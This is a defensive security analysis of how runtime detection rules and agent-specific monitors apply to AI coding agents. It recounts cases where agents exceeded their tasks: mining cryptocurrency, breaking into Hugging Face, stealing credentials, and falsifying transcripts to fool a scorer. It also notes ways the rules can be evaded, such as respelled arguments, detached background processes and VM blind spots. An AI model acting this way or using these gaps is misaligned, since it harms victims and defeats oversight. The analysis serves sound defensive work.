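A rule that detects one known exploit or container escape should work unchanged on agents, because the kernel grants extra rights the same way whether an agent or a person asks for them. Broader rules, which look for changes of user, new namespaces or writes to system files, will probably raise more false alarms where agents install software or run in their own sandboxes. Both expectations are inferred only from how the rules and the kernel work. The Sysdig researchers published no test of these rules, and the ACE recordings lack most of the events the rules need. Privilege-escalation rules also protect less against a hijacked agent than against most intruders, because the agent can do a great deal of harm with the rights it already has.

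### What the rules look for

Every Linux process runs under a numbered user account, and the kernel checks this number when the process tries to open a file or stop another program. Number 0 is root, the administrator's account, which can do almost anything. Ordinary users can gain root's rights through programs with the setuid bit, a mark on a program file that makes it run with the rights of the file's owner. One of these programs, `sudo`, starts as root, checks whether the user may run the requested command, and if so runs it.

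Falco has a rule for the system call `setuid`, which changes the user of a running process. The rule exempts root and known programs such as `sudo`. Another rule fires when someone uses `chmod` to add the setuid bit to a file. An intruder who briefly has root access can add the bit to a root-owned copy of bash and run the copy later to become root again. The kernel grants root's rights when it starts the copy, without a `setuid` call, so only the `chmod` rule can catch the intruder, and only when the bit is added.

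Some rules each target a single flaw in `sudo`. Elastic's *Potential Sudo Privilege Escalation via CVE-2019-14287* fires when `sudo` starts with the argument `-u#-1`. On unpatched machines, some users who were allowed to run commands as anyone except root could become root by asking for user number −1. The rule matches that argument exactly, so it misses the same request written with a space after `-u`, which reaches the sensor as two arguments. An agent that reads error messages and tries again may well find such a variant without meaning to avoid detection. Elastic's *Potential CVE-2025-32463 Sudo Chroot Execution Attempt* covers a newer flaw that lets an attacker use the `--chroot` option to make `sudo` load the attacker's own files.

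Elastic's *Potential Sudo Token Manipulation via Process Injection* rule fires only when one process injects code into another and `sudo` then changes the user. The attack it detects reuses the token that lets someone run `sudo` again without retyping the password, so it needs a running process with a valid token under the same user account. An agent on a developer's machine may find one whenever the developer has recently used `sudo`.

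Other rules concern namespaces, which the kernel uses to give a process its own view of the file system, the network or the list of users. A process can be root inside a new user namespace while remaining an ordinary user outside it, and attackers can use those root rights to prepare further attacks. Falco has one rule for `unshare`, a system call that creates namespaces, and one for `setns`, which moves a process into an existing namespace. A process that breaks out of a container may use `setns` to join the host's namespaces.

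Rules on container escapes are often narrower. One fires when a sufficiently privileged process in a container writes to `release_agent`. This file names a program that the kernel runs on the host, so changing it can give an attacker control outside the container. Other rules cover writes to `/etc`, where Linux keeps system settings, and to the directories that hold system programs.

Applied to agents, the four conditions of transfer give different results for each group:

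| Rule group | Coverage | Recall | Harmless agent work that may match | Response to an alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `setuid` calls and setuid bits | optional in Falco | as with a human intruder | installing a package that contains a setuid program | find out which program gained rights |
| Known `sudo` exploits | needs the program's arguments | good for the expected spelling | testing whether a machine is vulnerable | contain the machine, unless someone ordered the test |
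| New or changed namespaces | optional in Falco; `unshare` only in containers | as with a human intruder | starting the agent's own sandbox | check which program made the call |
| Container escapes | two specific methods in Falco's defaults | good for those methods | hardly any | contain the machine |
| Writes to system files | optional in Falco | misses writes by exempt programs | installing or configuring software | compare the change with the developer's request |

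The coverage column matters because a rule can't work on agents if nobody has loaded it. Only three of Falco's 25 stable rules are tagged for privilege escalation, and two of those cover container escapes. The third fires when one process attaches to another with `ptrace`, a system call that lets a program inspect and change another running program. On a laptop where the agent works outside a container, only the third of these rules can fire. According to Falco, debuggers are a common source of false alarms, so an agent that attaches one to find out why a program hangs may trigger the rule.

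### Installing software with `sudo`

Suppose a developer asks an agent to install PostgreSQL, and the agent runs `sudo apt-get install postgresql`. Falco's `setuid` rule should not fire, because it exempts `sudo` and root. Falco's rule for writes to program directories should not fire either, because it exempts package managers. But if the agent compiles a tool and copies it to `/usr/bin` with `sudo cp`, the rule on program directories fires at priority ERROR, even if the developer asked the agent to do that.

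Another optional rule raises an ERROR-level alert when a package manager starts inside a container. This is reasonable on production servers, where teams usually replace a container instead of changing it while it runs. But an agent in a development container may install packages often, and each installation would raise an alert.

Setting up an agent's sandbox can have the same effect. On Ubuntu 24.04 and later, Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* tells users to create a settings file under `/etc/apparmor.d` with `sudo tee`, so that the sandbox can create user namespaces. If a developer delegates this step to the agent, Falco's rule for writes to `/etc` will probably fire. For the same problem, OpenAI's *Sandbox* suggests a command that turns off the restriction on user namespaces for the whole machine. A security team should want to know about that change, because it lets every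 program create user namespaces, while Anthropic's file exempts only one.

The exemptions that prevent alerts on ordinary installations also help an attacker. If hidden instructions make an agent install a malicious package and the developer approves the `sudo` command, the package's installation scripts run as root. The rule for `setuid` calls has nothing unusual to match, because the attacker gained root's rights through the approved `sudo` command. `sudo` usually asks for a password at the terminal, which limits how often this can happen without a person present, but some development machines allow `sudo` without a password.

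### Can an agent's own sandbox raise the alarm?

On Linux, Claude Code and Codex both use bubblewrap, a program that starts a command in new namespaces so that the command can reach only part of the file system. Codex uses it by default, while Claude Code's users have to turn the sandbox on. According to OpenAI's *codex-linux-sandbox*, a guide to the sandbox component's source code, Codex requests a user namespace, a process namespace and, if the command may not use the network, a network namespace.

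Falco's `unshare` rule alerts when a process in a container calls `unshare` and lacks `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`, the capability that covers many administrative actions. The rule can't alert when an agent runs directly on a laptop, but an agent in a development container can easily meet the container and capability conditions. OpenAI's *linux-sandbox*, a note on a code change, describes Codex running as root in a container without `CAP_SYS_ADMIN`. Codex's sandbox failed to start there because it had not explicitly asked for a user namespace, so OpenAI changed Codex to always ask for one.

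Whether the third clause holds depends on which system call creates the namespace. Linux programs can create one with `unshare`, or with `clone` while starting a new process, and Falco's rule doesn't cover `clone`. OpenAI's documentation lists the namespaces but doesn't specify the calls. The bubblewrap option is called `--unshare-user`, but that name doesn't prove that the program calls `unshare`. To find out, someone would have to record the system calls of a sandboxed agent in such a container. There seems to be no confirmed report of this rule, or a similar one in an EDR product, firing on an agent's sandbox.

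If the rule does fire, it could fire on every sandboxed command. It doesn't check whether the call succeeded, so it could alert even in a container that blocks new namespaces. It also lacks the placeholder for local exceptions that many Falco rules have, so a team would have to edit the condition itself. Exempting every process named `bwrap`, bubblewrap's program name, would be risky because an attacker can run bubblewrap too. If a developer switched the sandbox off, the alerts would stop even though the agent had become more dangerous.

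The sandbox also affects what an exploit alert means. When Codex uses bubblewrap, it sets `PR_SET_NO_NEW_PRIVS`, a kernel flag that prevents a process and its children from gaining privileges through setuid programs. `sudo` can still start but can't become root, so a rule that matches the start of `sudo` with a suspicious argument still fires even though the exploit can't succeed by that route. The alert is still urgent if nobody requested a test, because something has led the agent to attempt an attack and its next command may run outside the sandbox.

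### Harm without extra rights

A coding agent usually has all its user's rights, so it can read the user's SSH keys, change source code and delete files without escalating its privileges. Privilege-escalation rules correctly don't fire on these actions, so they don't protect against them.

Docker's *Coding Agent Horror Stories* retells a case that a Reddit user reported in December 2025. The user asked Claude Code to clean up an old repository, and the agent deleted the user's entire home directory with a single command. The account comes from that one post, and Docker sells products that isolate agents. The deletion didn't require root, since people can delete their own home directories. Falco has a separate stable rule for programs that erase data in bulk. That rule might be relevant on Linux if its list included the program the agent used, but this machine was a Mac.

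A sandbox prevents some of this harm. By default, commands in Claude Code's sandbox can write only to the working directory, which would stop them from deleting the rest of the home directory. They can still read almost the whole computer, including `~/.ssh/` and the file with Amazon cloud credentials, unless someone blocks those paths. Anthropic notes that the sandbox covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while the agent's built-in file tools rely on Claude Code's permission system.

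A stolen cloud key can give an attacker far more power than root on a laptop. An administrator's key, for example, may let the attacker delete production servers. The company would consider this a privilege escalation, but the laptop's kernel records only a file read and a network connection.

Docker's control socket causes a similar problem on the machine itself. Programs use this local connection to send commands to the Docker service, which usually runs as root. Anthropic warns that access to the socket effectively gives access to the host. An agent can tell the service to start a container with the host's files mounted inside, then change those files as root, while the agent's own process stays under the same user. Falco's optional rules for privileged containers and sensitive mounts may record the new container, but only at priority INFO, and developers start containers all the time.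 Because `docker` doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, Anthropic advises users who need it to let it run outside the sandbox.

### Switching off the approval prompts

Command-line flags that turn off an agent's permission prompts remove a person's chance to refuse an action, but they don't change the agent's user account or operating-system rights. With Claude Code's `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, only an attempt to delete the home directory or the root of the file system still triggers a prompt.

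Older privilege-escalation rules can't detect that an agent's approval prompt has been turned off, because the prompt is part of the agent runtime. Turning it off doesn't involve a `setuid` call, and the commands that follow look like commands a user has approved. The sensor can record the flag that disables the prompt when the agent starts, but someone has to write a rule that recognizes that flag.

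Elastic wrote the rule *GenAI CLI Started with Unsafe Permission Bypass* to detect AI command-line tools started with flags that bypass permission checks. It matches known flags together with the names or installation paths of Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot and OpenCode. Elastic gives it medium severity and files it under defence evasion, not privilege escalation. It fires each time a matching program starts, so Elastic expects teams to add exceptions for automated builds and for developers who habitually use the flags.

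Codex's settings show how loosely the alert matches the risk. The results below follow from the rule's text and from OpenAI's description of the settings:

| How the user starts Codex | Approval prompts | Sandbox | Elastic's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| `--full-auto` | when Codex needs to leave the sandbox | on | fires |
| `--ask-for-approval never` | none | on, unless another setting removes it | fires |
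| `--sandbox danger-full-access --ask-for-approval never` | none | off | fires |
| no flags, but full access and no prompts set in `config.toml` | none | off | silent |

OpenAI describes `--full-auto` as the lower-risk choice for automation, yet the flag raises the same alert as a command that removes both the prompts and the sandbox. A user can also get full access without a flag for the rule to match, either through the settings file or by changing modes during a session. Elastic tells analysts to check for recent changes to the settings files, but the rule only examines program starts.

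Elastic also advises replacing all API keys and cloud credentials that the agent's account could reach. That makes sense if other alerts suggest that someone hijacked the agent, but a developer who uses the flag every morning would need new keys every day. If the flag is the only evidence, it is better to check whether the agent runs in an isolated environment and what it did after it started.

Removing the prompts can also weaken a sandbox that is still on. When a command fails because of the sandbox, Claude Code may retry it outside the sandbox, normally with the user's approval. With `--dangerously-skip-permissions`, it can retry without approval unless an administrator has disabled such retries. Anthropic blocks the flag when someone starts Claude Code as root or through `sudo`, except in a recognised sandbox. But an agent started under an ordinary account can run `sudo` later if the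 machine is set up to allow it without a password.

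## Have existing alarms caught agents in real incidents?

General-purpose alarms have fired on AI agents at Alibaba, Hugging Face and OpenAI, but the alerts often came late or did not lead anyone to stop the agents. Anthropic found its agents' intrusions only when it reviewed their records months later. The companies mostly describe their alerts in general terms, so readers can rarely tell which rule fired.

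Detecting an act and attributing it to an agent are separate steps. A security team detects an act when it notices, for example, that a server is probing neighbouring machines. It attributes the act when it finds out who or what was responsible. The team may conclude that an AI agent was responsible long before it learns whose agent it was.

### ROME at Alibaba

*Let It Flow* (2025) describes ROME, a coding agent that Alibaba trained partly through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and receives rewards for success. During these attempts, ROME probed the internal network, used the company's graphics processors to mine cryptocurrency, and opened a reverse tunnel to an outside address. None of these actions was requested in the prompts or needed for the tasks.

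The first warning came from Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall, which reported a burst of policy violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal machines and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining. The researchers describe the tunnel separately and don't say that the firewall flagged it, so the case doesn't show that a rule for detecting tunnels worked.

The firewall's rules were probably not written for agents. The researchers don't say how old the rules are, but scanning and mining are common signs of an ordinary break-in. The team first suspected a misconfigured network control or an outside intruder, so the alerts evidently didn't identify an agent as the source. The alerts were based on network traffic rather than system calls, so they support the Sysdig claim about runtime rules only indirectly.

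It probably helped that training servers are used for a narrow range of work. That work gives little reason to probe the internal network and no reason to mine cryptocurrency, so a rule against either should produce few false alarms. On a developer's laptop, an agent might probe the network because someone asked it to find out why a service was unreachable, and the same rule could then raise a false alarm.

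Tracing the alerts to the agent took more work. The violations recurred at irregular intervals over several training runs. The researchers compared the times of the firewall alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic consistently coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The model's logs contained the commands that had caused the traffic. A company that kept its firewall logs but no record of its agents' sessions would have had the same alerts but could not have explained them.

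The paper gives no dates, so readers can't work out how long the agent was active before the first alert or how long the team then took to identify it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit software vulnerabilities, and were looking for information that would help them pass. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 production workers, gained root access on at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part.

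The attack therefore included privilege escalation and exfiltration, two of the three groups in the Sysdig sentence. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT firm noze of the victim's own reconstruction, reports that the attack triggered signals in several layers of Hugging Face's defences, including runtime analysis and a SIEM (software that collects security records from many systems). But noze doesn't name the rules behind these signals, so it is unclear whether any of them was written for privilege escalation or exfiltration.

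Nobody raised the severity of the signals or connected them while the attack was developing, so they did not lead to a quick response. SANS, a security training organisation, describes the agents' reconnaissance as low-confidence probes, which may be one reason the early alerts attracted little attention. The agents also sent their commands and results through public web services, and noze points out that these do not set off alarms based on a domain's reputation.

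Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits the detection to a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts, and says that correlating several signals exposed the intrusion. This seems to contradict the later statement that correlation was missing, but both can be true if the system connected the signals only after the agents had done most of their work. In that case, the newer system identified the intrusion from evidence that older tools had already produced.

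Neither company gives the time of the first alert, but the published times put an upper limit on the delay. According to OpenAI, the agents first obtained internal configuration from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on July 11, and first ran a command on it at 16:07. The last action that Hugging Face recovered was at 14:14 UTC on July 13, after its security team had cut network access. The team therefore cut access at most about 58 hours after the first disclosure and 46 hours after the first command.

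Hugging Face recovered 7,677 of the agents' actions from Saturday, July 11, an average of more than five a minute. It has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

Elastic wrote afterwards that its production rules already cover the types of behaviour in this attack, and matched each stage to rules that customers can enable. This is weaker evidence than an alert during the attack, because Elastic chose the rules knowing what the attackers had done. An analyst at the time would have had to find the relevant alerts among all the others without that knowledge. Hugging Face had alerts and still missed the connection at first.

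By July 16, Hugging Face had attributed the intrusion to an autonomous AI agent system. The company described thousands of actions spread over many short-lived sandboxes, and tooling that appeared to come from a framework for security research. It had also used language models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of the usual days. But it did not know which model the agents used or who was running them.

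Hugging Face didn't need to know this to defend itself. It closed the vulnerabilities, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, as it would have done after a human attack. But only the agents' owner could stop them at their source, and that took another four days.

### Four warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had received warnings of its own, beginning in May:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What happened next |
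|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | an internal team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | agents continued to use such boards in June |
| June 27 | a monitoring tool reported a port sweep, a search for reachable services on many machines | responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| July 5 | monitoring raised an alert after an internal software-package service failed | responders found that agents had taken over the service, and took it offline |
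| July 19 | a monitoring tool reported unusual calls to identity services | responders began stopping the evaluation |

The three alerts were for port sweeps, outages and unusual account use, which concerned security teams long before AI agents existed. OpenAI doesn't say when the rules behind them were written. The alarms seem to have worked on agents, at least for detection.

The June 27 alert is the most instructive because the activity was detected and correctly attributed two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, yet the evaluation continued. OpenAI doesn't explain the on-call advice, but ExploitGym asks agents to attack software, so a port sweep may have looked like part of the assignment. If so, knowing that an agent was responsible made the alert seem less serious than one about an unknown intruder. The same problem arises on developers' machines when correctly flagged activity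 turns out to be requested work, except that here the agents had gone beyond their task.

The July 5 alert came about nine days after agents first gained administrator rights over the package service. Their heavy use had made the service unavailable, and the outage exposed them. Agents that used it more sparingly might have kept their access longer. Responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials, but incident response leaders didn't recognise the significance of the messages the agents had been exchanging. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on July 7, and agents were on the public internet again shortly after midnight UTC on July 8.

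OpenAI lists no alert of its own for the days when its agents were attacking Hugging Face. The next alert it lists came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's infrastructure. Responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37, about five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool's sensors, and gained root access on a host machine. That response time might be acceptable with a human intruder, but it left these agents enough time to do most of the damage.

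The link to Hugging Face emerged on July 20, when OpenAI's responders, investigating the new alert, found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with an outside service. When they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of the credentials because of its own incident. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same outside account. Willison (2026) notes with some amazement in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack against* that OpenAI had earlier asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI.

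So attribution to OpenAI's agents came nine days after the first disclosure of Hugging Face's data and required evidence from both companies. Hugging Face could see the intrusion but not its origin, while OpenAI had the agents' records but did not know they came from the intrusion in the news. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the technical report that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. Better detection rules would not have fixed the failure to act.

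### Can investigators trust an agent's own log?

The researchers at Alibaba relied partly on the model's logs to attribute the firewall alerts. That method would have needed more care at OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had successfully falsified parts of about 7% of them, for example by making it appear that they had run a different command. The falsifications they saw were all small, and the agents were trying to deceive the test's automated scorer, but a falsified command could also mislead an investigator.

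OpenAI observed attempts to manipulate the record of tool calls but reports that none affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the 7% figure unless the two refer to different records. Either way, investigators should check an agent's transcript against evidence the agent does not write, such as a sensor's record of which programs started. Sensors need protection too, since the agents obtained credentials for one on July 19.

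Wijk and colleagues did not examine how OpenAI detected or investigated the incident, so the dates of the alerts and the responses to them come from OpenAI's own account.

### Incidents found by looking back

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes Anthropic's review of 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

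The models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, in which the player has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to the prompt, they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its evaluation partner had noticed gave them access. In the most serious case, a model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data.

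Anthropic began the review on July 23 and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The earliest dated from April, at least 12 weeks before the review. Anthropic reached two of the three organisations, and neither had detected anything. This does not show that agents are harder to detect than people, because a human intruder using the same basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords, might also have gone unnoticed on those systems.

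In one of the incidents, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets. Many security teams have a rule that detects scanning, but it would be little use in an exercise where players must search for machines to attack. A rule that flags any connection to the public internet would have suited this environment better, because nobody expected such connections there and even one would have justified stopping the run. Anthropic acknowledges that real-time monitoring and a more thorough review of network logs could have helped.

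An automatic defence did react in another of the incidents. Claude had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then the package had run on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. PyPI didn't need to know who wrote the package to remove it, and the removal apparently did not lead anyone to Claude. Anthropic made that connection in its July review.

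The team at Alibaba detected the act first and identified the agent later. Anthropic instead began with transcripts it knew came from Claude and found the intrusions in them. This made attribution easy, but only a company that keeps complete records of its agents can search this way.

In another case discovered late, an OpenAI agent reportedly accessed a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on June 18, 2026. OpenAI learned of it in August, six to eleven weeks later. OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident doesn't mention the case. The dates alone don't establish whether an alarm went off at the portal, or whether OpenAI found the access in one of its reviews of past runs.

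### What the known cases have in common

| Incident | First notice | Did the alarm predate agents? | Delay | Attribution to an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME at Alibaba | cloud firewall | probably | unknown | later, by matching alert times with training records |
| Attack on Hugging Face, seen by the victim | several security tools, connected by a language model | the tools probably, the language model no | contained within 58 hours of the first disclosure | to an unknown agent by July 16, to OpenAI's on July 20 |
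| Earlier activity inside OpenAI | an internal team in May, monitoring alerts from June 27 | the alerts probably | about nine days from the first administrator access to the July 5 alert | June 27 for the port sweep |
| Medicare portal | unknown | unknown | six to eleven weeks until OpenAI knew | by August |
| Anthropic's evaluations | Anthropic's review of transcripts; PyPI removed one package | no alarm led to the discovery | at least 12 weeks for the earliest incidents | immediate, because the review began with Claude's transcripts |

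These cases can't be used to calculate recall, because incidents that no alarm caught are less likely to become known. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents, existing alarms catch 20, and later reviews find 5 of the other 80. The alarms would have caught 80% of the 25 publicly known incidents, but only 20% of all incidents.

Some successes are also missing from the list. If a firewall stops an agent at its first forbidden connection, the company has little reason to publish a report. Their absence would make existing alarms look worse than they are, and nobody knows which of the two effects is larger.

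This problem affects Anthropic's review less because the review started from a large set of runs rather than from alerts. But it found only three incidents, all in cybersecurity exercises. The agents at Alibaba and those that attacked Hugging Face were also in training or under evaluation, on infrastructure run by AI developers. The Sysdig sentence, by contrast, is about coding agents on ordinary companies' machines, where few security teams could search their agents' past sessions on a similar scale.

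## What do unchanged rules fail to see, and what have defenders added?

Some harmful actions by agents never reach the sensor, because the agent works in a virtual machine, in the cloud or only on text. Others set off an existing rule, but the alert doesn't show that an agent was responsible, what its user had asked for, or how urgently someone should respond. Vendors and researchers have built additions to address each gap. So far they have published demonstrations and some speed measurements, but no false-positive rates on ordinary agent work.

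### Actions outside the sensor's reach

Coding agents perform some actions without starting a separate program. When Claude Code reads a file with its built-in reader instead of `cat`, the agent runtime opens the file itself, so the sensor can record the opened file but no new program. A rule triggered by a particular program starting therefore doesn't fire, but a rule triggered by access to the file still can.

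EDR software misses a different part of the work done by Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general tasks on a user's files. Anthropic's *Claude Cowork architecture overview* explains that when a session runs on the user's device, file access, web fetches and local MCP servers run directly on it. Shell commands and any code Claude writes run inside a Linux virtual machine, which EDR software on the device cannot inspect. If a hijacked agent opened a reverse shell there, the shell and its redirected channels would exist only inside the virtual machine, so even a precise reverse-shell rule would have nothing to match. The virtual machine filters outgoing connections, which may stop the attempt.

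By October 2026, Cowork sessions, including the control loop, ran in Anthropic's cloud by default. When they do, a sensor on the laptop can record only what the session does on the device through the desktop app, such as opening a local file or using the browser. The cloud sandbox limits the damage because it can't reach the company's internal addresses and can connect only to approved destinations. But a file the user made available could still be sent to one of those destinations, and the laptop's sensor wouldn't record the transfer.

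Anthropic offers two other records of this work, which are the user sessions that companies can retrieve through its Compliance API and monitoring data in the OpenTelemetry format. As late as June 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Cowork desktop architecture overview* listed Cowork activity as absent from audit logs and the Compliance API, so the gap has since narrowed. But both records depend on the provider's own software and neither is a trace of system calls, so existing runtime rules can't run on them unchanged.

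Defenders can also monitor the virtual machine from outside. Elastic's medium-severity rule *Claude Cowork VM Boot Image Tamper* (2026) fires when a program other than Claude Desktop changes the virtual machine's boot files. An intruder with the user's rights could alter these files to run code inside the virtual machine, which EDR doesn't monitor by default. The rule may detect preparation for such an attack, but it can't detect what an agent does inside an unaltered virtual machine.

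SentinelOne, another EDR vendor, makes a much broader claim. In *SentinelOne’s Chris Corde On Why Traditional EDR Is ‘Flying Blind’* (Alspach, 2026), Corde, the company's chief product officer, says of agents inside larger platforms that "you can’t actually see them with traditional EDRs". He gave the interview in October 2026, the week after SentinelOne introduced a product for detecting agent behaviour.

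Anthropic's description of Cowork's virtual machine and cloud sessions supports Corde's claim, but Sophos's telemetry contradicts it for agents that run directly on a computer. Ordinary Windows rules recorded and blocked actions by Claude Code, Cursor and Codex, and analysts could follow the process tree back to the agent. Claude's language model runs on Anthropic's servers, and Claude Code runs as an ordinary process, contrary to Corde's description of Claude on a device as a virtual machine with the model embedded in it.

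SentinelOne's product relies partly on the company's existing EDR sensor, but it also links the user's prompt to the actions that follow. This suggests that conventional EDR often records an event but not its context.

### Attacks that change only text

Some attacks need no unusual system calls. For example, if a tampered tool reports a vulnerable package as safe, the agent installs it as it would any other, and the sensor records an ordinary installation.

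King and colleagues name three kinds of attack that leave no recognisable sign in either the system calls or the agent's transcript and tool list: manipulating a tool's results, hiding information in the delays between tool calls, and hiding information in the spacing of text. To detect them, a team would need additional sensors, such as a classifier for tool output and a monitor for timing.

Other attacks on text leave a weak signal in the system calls. When the attack was in reference material that the agent retrieved, the ten trained or prompted detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.703 on system calls and 0.906 on the transcript and tool list. For attacks that bias the agent's preferences, neither record worked well alone (0.701 on system calls and 0.687 on the transcript and tool list), but the two together reached 0.834. That result is uncertain because it comes from only 29 malicious sessions.

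Microsoft Defender can now block malicious instructions in the text that a tool returns to an agent, according to *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026). The feature started with Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. It can stop a prompt injection before the injection leads to a harmful system call. But a false statement that a package is safe contains no instruction to block. Shteinberg gives no figures on how many injections the feature stops or how often it blocks harmless text.

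### Which processes belong to an agent?

Shteinberg writes that most security teams can't see local agents at all, but also that these agents run as ordinary processes with little context. A sensor does record such processes, but its records don't identify which ones belong to an agent. The program's name is little help, because a process called `node` could be Gemini CLI or a web server.

Microsoft Defender now lists more than 20 types of local agents on Windows and macOS, and records each agent's user, connected MCP servers and settings such as automatic approval. A security team can search this inventory together with its other security data, for example to find agents on an administrator's computer that act without asking for approval. The inventory is still in preview, and Microsoft has not published how many agents it misses.

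Hernández and Lo Prete identify an agent by its installation path and process ancestry. The sensor has to recognise the runtime when it starts and then assign the programs below it to the same agent. They used this method in Sysdig's four agent-specific rules, which cover Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI:

| Rule | When it fires | Harmless activity that may match |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | an installer, package manager or download tool starts a process that matches a known agent's installation | a developer installs an approved agent |
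| Access to the agent's settings | a program outside the agent's process family reads or writes its settings directory | a backup program copies the directory |
| Sensitive file reads | the agent's process family reads a protected file | a developer asks the agent to repair an SSH login |
| Safety bypass | an agent starts with a flag that turns off its safety controls | an automated build runs in an isolated environment |

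The rule on settings covers cases where the agent may be the victim. Directories such as `~/.claude/` and `~/.codex/` hold tokens for the user's AI accounts, and any program running as that user can read them. Older credential rules are unlikely to list these directories.

Sysdig's rule works only if the sensor can identify which programs belong to the agent. Two days before the tunnel session on the developer's Mac, Elastic recorded the command `cat` writing to Claude's memory file. Claude was plausibly updating its own notes through a shell. If the sensor had recorded that Claude started `cat`, the rule would not raise an alert. Without that record, the same write would look like tampering by another program.

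According to Hernández and Lo Prete, Sysdig tuned the four rules on production workloads. They don't publish detection or false-positive rates for them.

Sysdig also lets customers use agent identity in their own rules. Its *Reference Library for Coding Agent Falco Threat Detection Rules* lists fields for the agent's name, the process at the top of its tree, its working directory and its MCP servers. Another field gives the session's effective approval mode. For Codex, this combines the command line, the user's profile and the settings file, so a rule could detect that someone had turned off approval prompts without using a flag. However, the sensor reads this value from the session transcript, so it depends on a file that the agent runtime writes.

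Background jobs can drop out of the agent's process tree. On the developer's Mac, the tunnel program ngrok ran first under a shell and later under `launchd`, the macOS service that starts background programs. A rule limited to Claude Code's descendant processes would miss the later activity. Elastic's malware detection, which classified the file itself, fired in both cases. An existing rule that ignores process ancestry can therefore catch activity that an agent-specific rule misses.

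King and colleagues list three settings that their method of assigning events to sessions doesn't cover: agents that run on a shared machine without a container or similar wrapper, agents that were already running when the sensor started, and agents inside editors or desktop applications. A developer can type commands in the same editor that runs the agent, so both sets of commands may descend from the editor's process, in which case process ancestry alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

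Cui, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Warden*, try to recover lost links by following an agent's influence through files as well as processes. Their Linux tool marks the agent's process and spreads the mark in four ways:

- A new process inherits the mark of the process that started it.
- A marked process marks any regular file it writes to.
- A process that reads a marked file becomes marked.
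- When a marked process ends, the process that started it becomes marked.

When a marked process or file influences another process or file, the tool marks that one too. Later events can't remove the mark.

In the test, an agent's script wrote a temporary file and renamed it, and an unrelated program on the machine later read it. Agent-Warden rebuilt the whole chain in all 120 runs, 30 for each combination of two ways of storing the marks and two types of processor. Langfuse, a tool that records the steps an agent application reports about itself, did not connect the program that read the file to the agent.

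All 120 runs repeated one prepared scenario, and the researchers did not count how many unrelated programs would be marked on a busy machine, which could be many. For example, if an agent writes the settings file for a new background service, systemd, the Linux service manager, becomes marked when it reads that file. Under the published rules, every service systemd starts afterwards inherits the mark. Agent-Warden would recover the link between the agent and the new service, but it would also link the agent to unrelated services.

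The tool also misses files that programs access by mapping them into memory. The marks on files do not survive a restart, but a background service may well start again afterward.

### What had the user asked for?

Knowing that a process belongs to an agent doesn't show whether the agent is doing what its user wants. Prempti, the experimental project that Grasso describes, moves the check to the tool call, where the agent declares what it is about to do. The Falco team introduced Prempti on May 12, 2026, according to CNCF, which hosts Falco.

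Before each tool call, a hook in Claude Code passes on details such as the tool's name, the command and the file path. Falco's rule engine compares these details with its rules, and Prempti then allows the call, blocks it or prompts the user to decide. If Prempti blocks the call, it sends the agent the reason. Teams can start in a mode that only logs the results.

The engine and the rule format are the same as for system calls, but the rules are new because a tool call has different fields. The defaults cover six areas:

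- access outside the project directory
- sensitive files
- attempts to turn off the agent's sandbox
- common attack techniques, including reverse shells and exfiltration
- tampering with MCP servers and skills
- ways to keep access to the machine

Asking the user is a simple way to learn the missing purpose of an action, since the user knows what they requested. For example, Prempti can prompt the user when an agent tries to read a file outside the project directory, because the read may be part of a repair or the start of a theft.

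A declared command is only text, though, so a small change in wording can be enough for a rule to miss it. One of Grasso's example rules blocks commands that feed content directly into a shell by looking for strings such as `| bash`. It would miss `|bash`, without the space. The version CNCF published also catches `|bash`, but neither matches when an agent saves a download with one command and runs it with the next.

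Compiled programs create a larger gap. If an agent writes a malicious program, compiles it and runs it, Prempti receives the commands to compile and run it, but not the system calls the program makes. Grasso recommends Falco's ordinary kernel monitoring to detect those calls. He also stresses that Prempti is not a sandbox, because an agent may act in a way the hook doesn't cover.

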